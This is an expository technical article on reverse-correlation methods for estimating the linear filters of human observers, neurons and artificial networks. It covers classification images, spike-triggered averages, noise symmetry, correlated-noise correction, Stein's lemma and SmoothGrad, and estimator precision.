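# Reverse correlation with controlled noise: estimating the linear filters of human observers and artificial vision networks

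## Background: noise, filters and the linear observer

Reverse correlation estimates what drives a system's responses by relating them to random variation that the experimenter put into the input. The system can be a person looking at a screen, a single nerve cell, or an artificial neural network that classifies images. The experimenter adds random noise to the stimulus, records both the noise and the response, and repeats this over hundreds, thousands or millions of trials. The result is an estimate of a linear filter, a set of weights that describe how strongly, and in which direction, each part of the input pushes the response. Caplette and Gosselin (2026), in *Time²*, credit the underlying idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. They also note that the experimenter can randomise orientations, spatial frequencies or the features of a deep network instead of pixels.

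### A single trial

Suppose a person has to report whether a faint vertical bar is present in the middle of a small grey patch. A computer draws the bar on a random half of the trials. On every trial it also adds a random amount of light or dark to each pixel, so the patch looks like television static. The person presses a key for "yes" or "no", and the computer stores the answer, whether the bar was there, and the value of the noise at every pixel.

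*External noise* is the random variation that the experimenter adds and records, and a *noise field* is the sample added on a single trial. Most experiments use *white noise*, in which the values at different pixels are uncorrelated, so knowing that one pixel is bright doesn't help predict its neighbour. It is *Gaussian* white noise if each value also follows a normal distribution.

On some trials without a bar, the pixels in the middle column happen to be slightly brighter than the rest. The patch then resembles one with a faint bar, and an observer who relies on brightness in that column is more likely than usual to give a false alarm by answering "yes". The cause is not visible in a single noise field, because the excess brightness is small and all the other pixels fluctuate just as much. Averaging a thousand noise fields that led to false alarms makes it visible. Pixels with no influence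 on the answer were as often dark as bright, so their average shrinks towards zero, while the pixels that influenced the answer keep a small surplus of brightness. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) give the same intuition for artificial classifiers, explaining that some noise patterns share features with one of the signals and bias the choice towards it, and that averaging over many trials reveals the shared pattern.

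There are four kinds of trial in such an experiment. A "yes" is a hit if the bar was present and a false alarm if it was absent; a "no" is a miss if the bar was present and a correct rejection if it was absent. The usual recipe averages the noise fields within each kind and combines the four averages:

classification image = (mean noise on hits + mean noise on false alarms) − (mean noise on misses + mean noise on correct rejections)

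The experimenter includes only the noise in this sum, not the bar, and the computer drew the noise without regard to whether a bar was present. So if a bar-shaped pattern appears in the result, it came from the person's answers and not from the stimulus. The pattern may be wider than the bar, have dark flanks, or sit a little to one side, and these differences are often what the experimenter wants to learn about.

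### The linear observer

To say what the averaged noise is an estimate *of*, one needs a model of how the answer comes about. The standard one is the *linear observer*, which multiplies the stimulus by one set of weights, adds some noise of its own and compares the sum with a fixed value:

s = w · (signal + external noise) + internal noise

answer "yes" if s > c

Here w is the *template*, the weights that the observer applies to the input. The dot stands for multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the products. The sum s is the decision variable, and c is the *criterion*, which is low for an observer who says "yes" readily and high for a cautious one. In a detection task, the "signal" on a bar-absent trial is a blank.

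*Internal noise* is variability inside the observer that makes responses to identical stimuli differ. The model needs it because people classify the same image differently on different presentations, as Ahumada (2001) notes in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*. Where the model places this noise matters little. Ahumada lets the criterion vary from trial to trial, which is equivalent to adding noise to the weighted sum. Murray and Gold (2004) remark in *Troubles with bubbles* that adding the noise to the stimulus before the weighting would not change their conclusions.

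In a toy case with five pixels in a row, the bar, when present, raises the middle pixel by 1. The observer's template is (0, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0), so it compares the middle pixel with its two neighbours and ignores the ends. The criterion is 0.5. On one bar-absent trial the noise field is (0.3, −0.8, 0.6, −0.4, 1.1), and the weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2. If the internal noise on that trial is −0.3, then s is 0.9 and the observer answers "yes", a false alarm. If the same field appears on another trial with internal noise of −0.9, then s is 0.3 and the observer answers "no". The last pixel is the brightest of the five, but it affects neither answer because its weight is zero.

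*Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the observer can tell the two stimuli apart. It is the distance between the mean internal responses to the two stimuli, in units of their standard deviation. In the toy case, the mean of s is 1 with the bar and 0 without it. If the external noise at each pixel and the internal noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the external noise contributes 1.5 to the variance of s and the internal noise contributes 1. The standard deviation of s is then about 1.58, and d' is about 0.63. Because d' does not depend on the criterion, a cautious observer and one who readily says "yes" can have the same sensitivity but give very different numbers of "yes" answers.

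The *ideal observer* makes the best possible use of the stimulus and is the standard for judging other observers. For white Gaussian noise, its template is the difference between the two signals, and it has no internal noise. In the toy case, it would use only the middle pixel and reach a d' of 1. Ahumada defines an observer's efficiency as the squared ratio of the observer's d' to the ideal observer's, which is 0.4 here. A person can fall short of the ideal through a poor template, internal noise or both. In this example, the unnecessary weights on the neighbours cut efficiency to two thirds, and the internal noise multiplies that by 0.6.

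The linear observer is an old model and plainly too simple, but it remains the usual starting point. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* uses the same scheme to simulate subjects, whose responses are the sign of a weighted sum plus noise. Murray and Gold defend the model as a good first approximation to many aspects of human performance and as a baseline for interpreting departures from it.

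### Kernels, and what lies beyond one template

Experimenters cannot observe the template directly, but they can compute a *first-order kernel*, the linear part of the relation between noise and response. A *classification image* is a first-order kernel computed from the choices of an observer or classifier and displayed as an image, for example with light pixels for positive weights and dark pixels for negative ones. For a linear observer in white Gaussian noise, the classification image is, on average, proportional to the template, though this has to be proved. Borji and Lin use "template", "bias map" and "classification image" interchangeably. This causes no problems as long as the linear model holds, but a classification image exists for any system that gives responses, including systems that have no single template. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*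 describes the linear template as a strong assumption and warns that the image may be distorted to the degree that the observer violates it.

An observer can be nonlinear by responding to combinations of pixels. For example, an observer might answer "yes" whenever two neighbouring pixels match, both bright or both dark. Each pixel is then bright as often on "yes" trials as on "no" trials, so the first-order kernel is flat. The answer depends only on the product of the two values. A *second-order kernel* maps how pairs of noise values jointly affect the response, so it can reveal this kind of nonlinear processing. Both kinds of kernel belong to the same mathematical family. Vito Volterra, and later Wiener, described a system's response as a series made up of a constant, a weighted sum of the inputs, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and so on. Later terms take more data to estimate,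 since the number of pairs, for example, grows with the square of the number of pixels.

Another departure is *intrinsic uncertainty*, in which the observer uses many templates, such as shifted copies of one template, because they do not know the exact position or form of the signal. Even if the bar appears in the same place on every trial and the experimenter says so, a person whose eyes drift or whose sense of position is imprecise still has to monitor several places and answer "yes" if any of them seems to contain the bar. False alarms then come from noise that resembles a bar slightly to the left on one trial and slightly to the right on the next, and averaging these patterns together blurs the resulting image. Ahumada suspected uncertainty about position when one of his own images was blurrier than he would expect from the optics of the eye.

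### Yes/no and two-alternative designs

The bar experiment has a *yes/no* design, in which the observer sees one stimulus per trial and judges whether it contains the signal. In a closely related design, each trial shows one of two signals and the observer reports which it was. For example, a person might see a noisy 1 or a noisy 7 and have to name the digit. The classification image is calculated in the same way, with "1" and "7" in place of "yes" and "no". Its weights are positive where brightness favours one digit and negative where it favours the other.

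In a *two-alternative forced-choice* design, each trial has two noisy stimuli, and the observer must pick the one that contains the signal. The stimuli can appear side by side or one after the other, and the second arrangement is usually called *two-interval* forced choice. A linear observer computes the weighted sum for each stimulus and picks the larger, so the analysis uses the difference between the two noise fields. An observer with no preference for either interval has a criterion of zero on that difference, which leaves one less nuisance parameter in the analysis. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* uses a variant based on the noise's power spectrum, which describes how much of each spatial frequency and orientation the noise contained. On every trial, the experimenters subtracted one interval's spectrum from the other's and put the difference into one of four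 bins, according to which interval held the signal and whether the answer was correct. They then averaged within the bins and compared correct trials with errors.

### Origins in hearing and neurophysiology

The method came into neuroscience through research on hearing. In 1968 the Dutch researchers de Boer and Kuyper published a method they called triggered correlation, in which one plays noise, records a neuron's spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal), and looks back from each spike at the noise that came just before it. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, explain that "reverse" refers only to this looking back. Looking ahead from each moment of the stimulus to the response would give the same correlation, but a neuron is silent most of the time, so starting from the spikes is quicker. The result is the *spike-triggered average*,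 the mean stimulus weighted by a neuron's spikes or, in an artificial network, by a unit's activation. Vision researchers soon adapted the method. In 1975 Erich Sutter recorded the position of a moving dot on one tape and the spikes of a neuron in a cat's visual cortex on another. He then played the tapes back with a small delay between them and used each spike to trigger a camera, so that the averaging took place on the film. By the time Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) reviewed the technique in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, physiologists had applied it to the retina, the relay station between retina and cortex, and the primary visual cortex.

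The work on human judgements began separately. In 1965 Albert Ahumada, then a graduate student, tape-recorded the noise in a tone-detection experiment to find out what in the sound led listeners to say they heard a tone. The tones were so weak that the digitised recordings contained no trace of them. He then narrowed the noise band, played the same tape to his listeners repeatedly to average out their internal noise, and reduced each sound to the energy passing through a filter tuned to the tone. These changes finally produced results he could use for his thesis. In 1971 he and Lovell switched to computer-generated sounds with known frequency components, and regressed listeners' ratings on the energy in each component. The results, which Ahumada later described as essentially auditory classification images, were already inconsistent with the simplest linear model.

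Ahumada first tried the same method with images twenty-five years later, in 1996. The task measured vernier acuity, the ability to see whether two lines are aligned. The left line stayed fixed, and the right one was either level with it or one pixel higher. The image he later reprinted came from 1,600 trials in which he was the observer. He combined the four averages with equal weight, a choice he later admitted was arbitrary at the time. The technique then spread mainly through vision research, and *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* notes that hearing research had made little use of it, even though it was devised for that field. Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviews the fifteen years after the vernier study, when the method became common in studies of spatial vision, perceptual organisation and visual search.

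The spike-triggered average and the classification image are closely related, despite their separate histories. If we score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and treat these scores as spikes, the spike-triggered average on trials of pure noise is the mean noise field on "yes" trials. Because the noise averages to zero across all trials, the mean on "no" trials is the same pattern with its sign reversed, and subtracting one from the other changes only the scale. This is why Borji and Lin could apply both methods to artificial networks with hardly any change, using classification images for the network's final choices and spike-triggered averages for units inside it.

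### The two questions

Researchers use the method to find out which parts of an image influence a system's answers. Accuracy alone seldom shows this. Craig Abbey, a vision researcher, gives an example in *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis*, an article published by the optics society SPIE. Readers see ten pairs of noisy images, and one image in each pair has a faint blob at its centre. A simple model that follows the obvious strategy of picking the image with the brighter centre gets only six pairs right, while most people get many or all of them. So people probably compare the centre with its surroundings, and a map of the weights they give to each part of the image would show how. A classification image shows every region that influences the answer, including regions that lead the observer to answer wrongly. Murray and Gold contrast it with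 the bubbles method, which reveals small random fragments of a picture and finds the fragments that help people to answer correctly.

Researchers also use classification images to test whether two observers rely on the same parts of the stimulus. The observers can be two people, a person and a mathematical model, or a person and a trained network. Two observers can have the same d' with quite different templates if one has good weights and a lot of internal noise and the other has poor weights and very little. As Abbey points out for models, the comparison can be useful even when the linear observer is known to be wrong. A researcher can run a nonlinear model through the same experiment as the people, compute its classification image in the same way, and check whether it matches theirs. A mismatch is evidence against the model, but a match is weaker evidence for it because different mechanisms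 can produce the same first-order kernel.

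## Theory: why averaging noise by response recovers a filter

On each trial, the observer answers "A" or "B". If the observer is linear and the noise is white and Gaussian, the mean noise field on "A" trials minus the mean noise field on "B" trials is, on average, a positive multiple of the template. Ahumada gives a full proof, which relies on the fact that white Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction.

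### The proof for a linear observer

In an example with three pixels, the observer's template is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The external noise at each pixel and the internal noise each have a standard deviation of 1. There is no signal and the observer has no bias, so the observer answers "A" whenever the weighted sum of the pixel noise plus the internal noise is above zero.

A noise field with three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space, with the pixel values n₁, n₂ and n₃ as its coordinates. The same point can also be described along other axes. Let one axis run along the template and the other two at right angles to it:

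u = 0.8 n₁ + 0.6 n₂

v = −0.6 n₁ + 0.8 n₂

n₃ (unchanged)

The first of these, u, is the number the observer computes from the noise. White Gaussian noise forms a round cloud of points, so rotating the axes doesn't change its statistics, and u, v and n₃ are again independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The observer's answer depends only on u and the internal noise. Because v and n₃ are independent of both, they average zero on "A" trials, as they do over the whole experiment.

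The sum of u and the internal noise has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. On "A" trials the sum is positive, and the positive half of a standard normal curve has a mean of 0.80, so the sum averages 0.80 × 1.41 = 1.13. Its two parts have equal variances, so each contributes half of this average, and u averages 0.56. Rotating back to the original axes gives a mean noise field of 0.56 × (0.8, 0.6, 0), or (0.45, 0.34, 0). The "B" trials give the same field with its sign reversed, so the expected difference is about (0.90, 0.68, 0). Like the template, it has a 4:3 ratio between its first two values and a zero in the third.

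Nothing changes with more pixels, except that there are more axes with no bearing on the answer. For a template w of any length |w|, external noise with standard deviation σ and internal noise with standard deviation τ, the result is

mean noise on "A" − mean noise on "B" = k w

k = σ² φ(b) / [p_A p_B √(σ²|w|² + τ²)]

Here p_A and p_B are the proportions of the two answers, b is the number of standard deviations by which the criterion exceeds the mean of the decision variable, and φ(b) is the height of the standard normal curve at b. In the example, φ(0) is 0.399, both proportions are 0.5 and the square root is 1.41, so k is 1.13. Because k is the same for every pixel, it scales the image without changing its shape.

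A signal adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum, which has the same effect as lowering the criterion by that amount, so the proof holds separately for the trials with each signal. The mean noise is a positive multiple of the template on hits and on false alarms, and a negative multiple on misses and on correct rejections. Adding the first two averages and subtracting the other two, with any positive weights, therefore estimates the template up to scale. Ahumada originally chose equal weights arbitrarily, but this result shows that they are valid, though other weights can be more precise. The proof also covers two-alternative designs, because the difference between two independent fields of white Gaussian noise is also white Gaussian noise.

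The criterion does affect how much each average contributes. If the observer in the example becomes cautious and answers "A" on only 16% of trials, the mean noise is about (0.86, 0.65, 0) on "A" trials and (−0.16, −0.12, 0) on "B" trials. The "A" average is larger because it takes unusual noise to produce the rarer answer. Ahumada noticed in his first images that the averages from error trials looked clearer than those from correct trials. His later analysis explains that errors were the rarer outcome, so their expected averages were larger.

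### Internal noise shrinks the image

Without internal noise, u would account for the whole surplus on "A" trials, and the expected difference in the example would be (1.28, 0.96, 0). Internal noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to (0.90, 0.68, 0), and a standard deviation of 2 reduces it to (0.57, 0.43, 0). The ratio between the pixels stays the same. Internal noise is independent of the external noise at every pixel, so it can flip some answers but can't link the answer to a pixel that the template ignores. Ahumada expresses the shrinkage as a factor of 1/√(1 + γ²), where γ² is the variance of the internal noise divided by the variance that the external noise contributes to the decision variable. Lapses, in which a person presses a key at random, also weaken the image without changing its shape.

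A faint image can therefore come from an observer with a lot of internal noise. The absolute size of the weights can't be inferred from the size of the kernel, because doubling the template, the criterion and the internal noise together would leave every answer unchanged. To measure the internal noise separately, Ahumada proposes showing the same noise field twice and counting how often the two answers agree. The observer in the example would give the same answer both times on two thirds of such pairs, compared with all of them if it had no internal noise.

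### Why the noise must be symmetric

The proof used the criterion only to calculate k. The shape of the result follows from the noise affecting the response only through u, so the response could be any function of u, such as a firing rate that stays at zero up to a threshold, rises steeply and then levels off. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, proved the result for a neuron that applies one linear filter and then an arbitrary fixed nonlinearity. The proof requires the noise to have *spherical symmetry*, but not to be Gaussian. Spherical symmetry means that any two noise fields of the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared pixel values) are equally probable.

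Each noise field has a mirror image across the line through the template. With the template (0.8, 0.6), the mirror image of the field (1, 0) is (0.28, 0.96). Both fields have length 1, so they are equally probable. Both have a weighted sum of 0.8, so the neuron responds to them equally strongly on average. Their sum is (1.28, 0.96), which is 1.6 times the template, because the parts at right angles to the template cancel. All noise fields can be paired this way, and every pair adds a multiple of the template to the spike-triggered average.

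Once the filter is known, the nonlinearity is easy to find. The researcher calculates the filter's output for every stimulus, groups stimuli with similar outputs and plots each group's mean response. Chichilnisky did this for retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain, in macaques and salamanders. Most of the several hundred cells were plainly nonlinear, so a purely linear analysis would have failed. For one macaque cell, the fitted model predicted the spikes on a single presentation of a new stimulus with a typical error of 0.384 spikes per time bin. The average response to nine earlier presentations of the same stimulus predicted them about equally well, with an error of 0.382. This suggests that one filter followed by a nonlinearity is a realistic model of at least some cells early in the visual pathway, though Chichilnisky expected it to fit less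 well deeper in the brain.

According to Paninski's *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* (2003), if the noise is spherically symmetric, the average converges on the direction of the filter as long as the filter's mean output on response trials differs from zero. The nonlinearity can otherwise take any form, even a discontinuous one. Paninski traces the earliest version of this result to a 1952 paper by Bussgang and adds a converse. If the noise is not spherically symmetric, there is always some filter and nonlinearity for which the average stays wrong even with unlimited data.

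The system responds in the same way to all noise fields that share a value of u, so their contribution to the average is proportional to their mean. Error can arise when that mean does not lie along the template, so the final average is guaranteed to lie along the template only if the mean does for every value of u. Spherically symmetric noise meets this condition for any template, and Paninski's proof shows that no other kind of noise does.

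### Binary noise and clipping

Many experimenters use binary noise, in which each pixel takes one of two values, because it allows higher contrast than Gaussian noise. It is white but not spherically symmetric. With two pixels that are each +1 or −1, there are only four possible noise fields. For the template (0.8, 0.6) their weighted sums are:

| Noise field | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 |
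| (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.4 |

An observer without internal noise and with a criterion of zero answers "A" to the first two fields. The second pixel is bright in one and dark in the other, so the difference between the averages is (2, 0), which gives that pixel no weight even though its true weight is 0.6. If the criterion rises to 1, only (1, 1) leads to "A" and the difference becomes (1.33, 1.33), as if the two weights were equal. More trials would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

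The bias is usually smaller in real cases. Internal noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs the sharp criterion, and with a criterion of zero it brings the difference to (1.00, 0.68), so the second pixel appears to have 68% of the first one's weight when it really has 75%. Chichilnisky also lists conditions under which binary noise causes no bias. One is an exactly linear response, and another is half-wave rectification, in which the neuron passes on positive outputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The one most likely to help in practice is that each input to the neuron sums many independent noise values, as a photoreceptor does when the frames change faster than it can follow. Such sums are nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. For a similar reason, the bias is small if the template spreads smoothly over many small pixels and no single pixel dominates the sum.

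Other departures from spherical symmetry distort the estimate differently. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, simulated a neuron with one filter and an S-shaped nonlinearity. When they drew each pixel from a uniform distribution, the estimate shifted towards a "corner" of the stimulus space, where all the pixels have extreme values, much as it did with the high criterion in the binary example. When they lit or darkened only one pixel at a time, the estimate shifted towards a single axis, overstating one pixel's weight and understating another's. Experimenters seldom know the nonlinearity in advance, so Schwartz and colleagues recommend checking the result against a control measurement with spherically symmetric noise.

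Clipping can distort Gaussian noise. A screen has a darkest and a brightest level, and networks usually take inputs within a fixed range, so software often replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. On a uniform mid-grey background with limits two standard deviations away, clipping changes about 5% of the values and does little harm. Tighter limits push more values to the two extremes, which makes the noise more like binary noise.

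The problem is worse if the background is a picture. A pixel that is already white can become darker but not brighter, so half of its noise values have no effect. Even for a linear system, the estimated weight of such a pixel is half its true value if the experimenter averages the noise as drawn, and about a third if they average it as displayed. A measured map may then be weak in the bright and dark parts of the picture for reasons unrelated to the observer. Dividing by the variance of the displayed noise at each pixel restores the weights if the response is linear. This correction is not exact for a nonlinear response, so it is safer to lower the contrast of the picture or the noise until clipping is rare.

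### Correlated noise

Experimenters sometimes want noise whose neighbouring pixels vary together, as they do in natural scenes. The *covariance matrix* Σ describes such noise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel, and its other entries measure how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. For Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the mean noise field among trials with a given u is proportional to Σw, so the classification image is too. Σw is a blurred version of the template.

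Suppose there are two pixels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the observer uses only the first, so w is (1, 0). Then

Σw = (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0.8)

The second pixel seems to matter almost as much as the first, although the observer ignores it completely. It tends to be bright whenever the first is bright, so it is bright on most "A" trials. Multiplying the result by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ undoes the damage:

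Σ⁻¹ (1, 0.8) = ((1 − 0.64)/0.36, (0.8 − 0.8)/0.36) = (1, 0)

In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, Abbey and Eckstein apply this correction by multiplying each noise field by Σ⁻¹ before averaging, which gives the same result as correcting the average afterwards. Borji and Lin point out that the corrected spike-triggered average is equivalent to an ordinary least-squares regression of the responses on the stimuli. The regression estimates the effect of each pixel with the others held constant, which the plain average does not do when the pixels vary together.

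Geometrically, correlated Gaussian noise is a round cloud stretched into an ellipsoid. Simoncelli and colleagues describe the correction as squeezing the cloud back into a sphere, a step called whitening, then averaging and returning to the original space. If a matrix M whitens the stimuli, the experimenter recovers the weights on the original pixels by multiplying the average of the whitened stimuli by the transpose of M. Chichilnisky warns against using the inverse of M, which would bring back the blur caused by the correlations.

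The corrected estimate is less precise in directions where the noise varies little. In the two-pixel example, the pixels usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. The experiment therefore provides little information about the difference, and after the correction the sampling error in that direction is three times as large as in the direction of the sum. The imbalance can be far worse in large images with strong correlations, so corrected images are often grainy.

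More data makes the estimated filter less grainy, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the noise is both correlated and non-Gaussian. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* demonstrates this bias with a simulated neuron that fires when its filter's output, plus some noise, crosses a threshold. The simulation weighted each stimulus by the neuron's exact firing rate, which is equivalent to having unlimited data, and the corrected average still differed from the true filter. The difference grew with the strength of the nonlinearity. Inverting Σ removes correlations between pairs of pixels, but it doesn't generally make a non-Gaussian stimulus distribution spherically symmetric.

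### Any nonlinear system: the average gradient

So far the response has depended on one weighted sum, and for many systems this is false. A deep network applies millions of weights in many layers, and no single template sits anywhere inside it. A result known as Stein's lemma nevertheless gives the first-order kernel a definite meaning for almost any system, provided the noise is Gaussian. Let x be the base image to which the experimenter adds white Gaussian noise n, and let f be the system's mean response to an image, for example the probability of answering "A". Then

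E[n f(x + n)] = σ² E[∇f(x + n)]

where E denotes the average over all noise fields. The gradient ∇f lists how steeply the response changes with each pixel. The left side is what reverse correlation measures, the average of the noise weighted by the response. The right side is the gradient of the response averaged over noisy versions of the base image.

The proof for one pixel takes a few lines. The normal density g(n) has the slope g′(n) = −n g(n)/σ², so n g(n) can be replaced by −σ² g′(n):

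E[n f(x + n)] = ∫ n f(x + n) g(n) dn = −σ² ∫ f(x + n) g′(n) dn = σ² ∫ f′(x + n) g(n) dn

The last step uses integration by parts to move the derivative from g to f. With many pixels, the same calculation applies to each pixel. For correlated Gaussian noise, Σ replaces σ², which gives the same covariance correction as before. If f is the probability of "A", the left side equals p_A times the mean noise on "A" trials. The mean noise on "A" trials minus the mean noise on "B" trials then equals the right side divided by p_A p_B.

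The earlier results follow directly. If the response depends only on w · x, its gradient at every image is a multiple of w, so averaging over noisy images changes the gradient's size but not its direction. In other systems, the gradient varies in direction from image to image, and the kernel averages these gradients.

The blend depends on the base image and the strength of the noise. Suppose a system with two pixels gives the response x₁ + x₂³. Around a blank image, noise with standard deviation σ gives an average gradient of (1, 3σ²). When σ is 0.1, this is (1, 0.03), so the second pixel seems irrelevant, but when σ is 1, it is (1, 3), so the second pixel seems more important than the first. If the base image is (0, 1), the second weight is above 3 at any noise level. Each of these kernels correctly describes the system's average behaviour in one region around one image. A kernel reported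 without its base image and noise level is therefore incomplete, unless there is good reason to think the system has a single template.

### The link to SmoothGrad

Researchers who study artificial networks compute the same quantity under another name. They often explain a network's output by displaying its gradient with respect to the pixels as an image. These maps are often speckled because the gradient can change sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. This average estimates the right side of Stein's lemma without the factor σ².

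In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used Stein's lemma to prove that, for Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance matrix Σ, the expected SmoothGrad map equals Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between the noisy input and the network's output. The paper also shows that a version of LIME has the same expected result. LIME explains a model's output by perturbing one input many times and fitting a simple model to the responses, and this version uses Gaussian perturbations and a linear fit. The linear fit is the same regression that corrects a classification image for correlated noise. *GLIME* (2023) derives the identity again and adds that the map approaches the ordinary gradient at the base image as the noise goes to zero. Earlier, in neuroscience, *Intrinsic gain modulation and adaptive neural coding*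 (2008) applied the integration by parts behind Stein's lemma to the spike-triggered average of a neuron that receives a steady input plus Gaussian noise.

SmoothGrad needs the network's weights to calculate gradients. Reverse correlation needs only the responses, so it also works on people and on networks that researchers can query but whose weights they can't access. However, SmoothGrad gets more information from each sample, because a gradient has a value for every pixel, while a response is a single number.

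The two methods also differ when the response is a bare choice. A network's final decision jumps from one class to another at a boundary and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient is zero at almost every image, and the average of those gradients is zero too. Reverse correlation still works because the probability of a choice, averaged over the noise, changes smoothly as the base image changes. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) states in its first proposition that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred version of f, in which each value is a Gaussian-weighted average of the values around it. This gradient equals the average of f's gradients when f has no jumps. Unlike that average, it remains meaningful when f does have jumps, and reverse correlation measures it.

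Stronger noise blurs f over a wider region, which makes the map more stable but less specific to the base image. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the rate at which a SmoothGrad map changes from one image to the next has an upper bound proportional to 1/σ. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) derives a bound of the same form for changes in the network's weights. Doubling σ therefore halves both bounds, but the map then describes images that look less like the one the researcher wanted to explain.

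### Three simple nonlinearities

Stein's lemma makes it easy to predict what reverse correlation will return for a given mechanism. In the three cases below, the base image is blank and the noise has zero mean.

A rectified filter responds with max(0, w · n), like a neuron that can't fire at a negative rate. Its gradient is w when w · n is positive and zero when w · n is negative. Each case occurs half the time, so the average gradient is w/2. The kernel therefore has the same shape as the template but is half its size.

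A squared filter gives the response (w · n)², which is equally large whether the noise matches the template or its negative. The gradient is 2(w · n)w, and its average is zero because w · n is positive as often as negative. Paninski's second condition rules out this case. The kernel is blank even though the response depends entirely on the template, so a blank classification image is no evidence that an observer ignores the stimulus. In *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a simulated unit of this kind had a spike-triggered average that correlated only 0.061 with the true filter.

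A second-order analysis can find the missing filter. If we weight the noise fields by the squared response, their mean stays at zero, but their variance along the template is three times as large as in any other direction. In the same simulation, using the direction with unusual variance as the estimate recovered the filter with a correlation of 0.989. The sign of the filter remains unknown, since a template and its negative produce identical responses. The method also places stricter requirements on the noise. Paninski showed that spherical symmetry is not enough, and only Gaussian noise guarantees a correct result. When Schwartz and colleagues used binary noise on a simulated neuron with two suppressive filters, the analysis found both filters and two spurious ones.

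A non-blank base image can also restore the first-order kernel. Around an image x, the average gradient of the squared filter is 2(w · x)w. This gradient has the template's shape if x resembles the template, and the same shape with the opposite sign if x resembles the template's negative.

The third mechanism computes two filters and responds with the larger output, max(w₁ · n, w₂ · n). This is a simple model of intrinsic uncertainty between two positions. The gradient is w₁ when the first filter has the larger output and w₂ when the second does. Around a blank image, each filter has the larger output exactly half the time, even if one has larger weights, so the kernel is (w₁ + w₂)/2. If the filters are copies of a narrow bar in neighbouring positions, the kernel shows a single bar twice as wide and half as strong as the bar in either filter.

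Averages of this kind can be misleading. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that summed the rectified and squared outputs of four filters, each tuned to a different orientation. The spike-triggered average had a round centre and a surround of the opposite sign, with no preference for any orientation. Someone who saw only this average would reasonably conclude that the neuron was a spot detector.

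Kernels measured around different base images can distinguish the maximum of two narrow filters from one broad filter, which a single kernel can't do. Let the two filters be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each responds to one pixel. Around a blank image the kernel is (0.5, 0.5), the same as for one broad filter with those weights. If the base image brightens the first pixel by one standard deviation of the noise, the first filter has the larger response on 76% of trials and the kernel becomes (0.76, 0.24). If the noise is four times weaker with the same base image, the first filter almost always has the larger response and the kernel is nearly (1, 0). The broad filter would give (0.5, 0.5) in all three experiments.

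## Theory of precision: number of trials and choice of estimator

The proofs above describe the average result over infinitely many trials. After a finite number of trials, the classification image is the scaled template plus random error at every pixel. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2002), in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, worked out how large this error is for a linear observer and how to combine the noise fields to keep it small.

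### The four averages and the value of errors

Call the two signals A and B, and suppose that each appears on half of the trials. N_AB stands for the mean noise field on trials with signal A and answer "B", and the other three averages follow the same pattern. The classification image is

C = (N_AA + N_BA) − (N_AB + N_BB)

If A is the bar and B is the blank, this is the familiar formula that adds the averages for hits and false alarms and subtracts those for misses and correct rejections. Equal weights are the best possible for an unbiased observer, who favours neither answer, even though an average over few trials contains more random error than an average over many. The ideal weight for each average is its expected size divided by the variance of its error. When an outcome is rare, both increase by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

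Suppose the observer is right on 75% of trials. The noise has to overcome the signal to cause an error, so the mean noise field is three times as strong on error trials as on correct trials. Errors make up a quarter of the trials but provide three quarters of the signal-to-noise ratio. If the observer is right on 90% of trials, errors make up a tenth of the trials and provide 90% of the signal-to-noise ratio.

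### The signal-to-noise formula

For an unbiased linear observer in white Gaussian noise, Murray and colleagues derive

S = n · σN²/(σN² + σZ²) · g(d′/2)² / [G(d′/2) G(−d′/2)]

Here n is the total number of trials. The external noise contributes a standard deviation of σN to the decision variable, and the internal noise has a standard deviation of σZ. The function g is the standard normal density (φ in the previous section), and G is its cumulative distribution function. An unbiased observer with sensitivity d′ is right on a fraction G(d′/2) of trials and wrong on the remaining G(−d′/2). The signal-to-noise ratio S is the squared length of the expected classification image divided by the variance of the random error at one pixel.

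The earlier example with the template (0.8, 0.6, 0) had no signal and equal amounts of internal and external noise. Its expected image was (0.90, 0.68, 0), which has a squared length of 1.27. After 100 trials, each of the two averages includes about 50 noise fields, so the error variance of their difference is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 per pixel. Dividing 1.27 by 0.04 gives S ≈ 32, which matches the formula's 100 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 32.

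S is proportional to the number of trials. The middle factor is the share of the decision variable's noise that the experimenter recorded, so internal noise as strong as the external noise halves S. Raising the contrast of the external noise increases S, as long as the internal noise does not rise with it.

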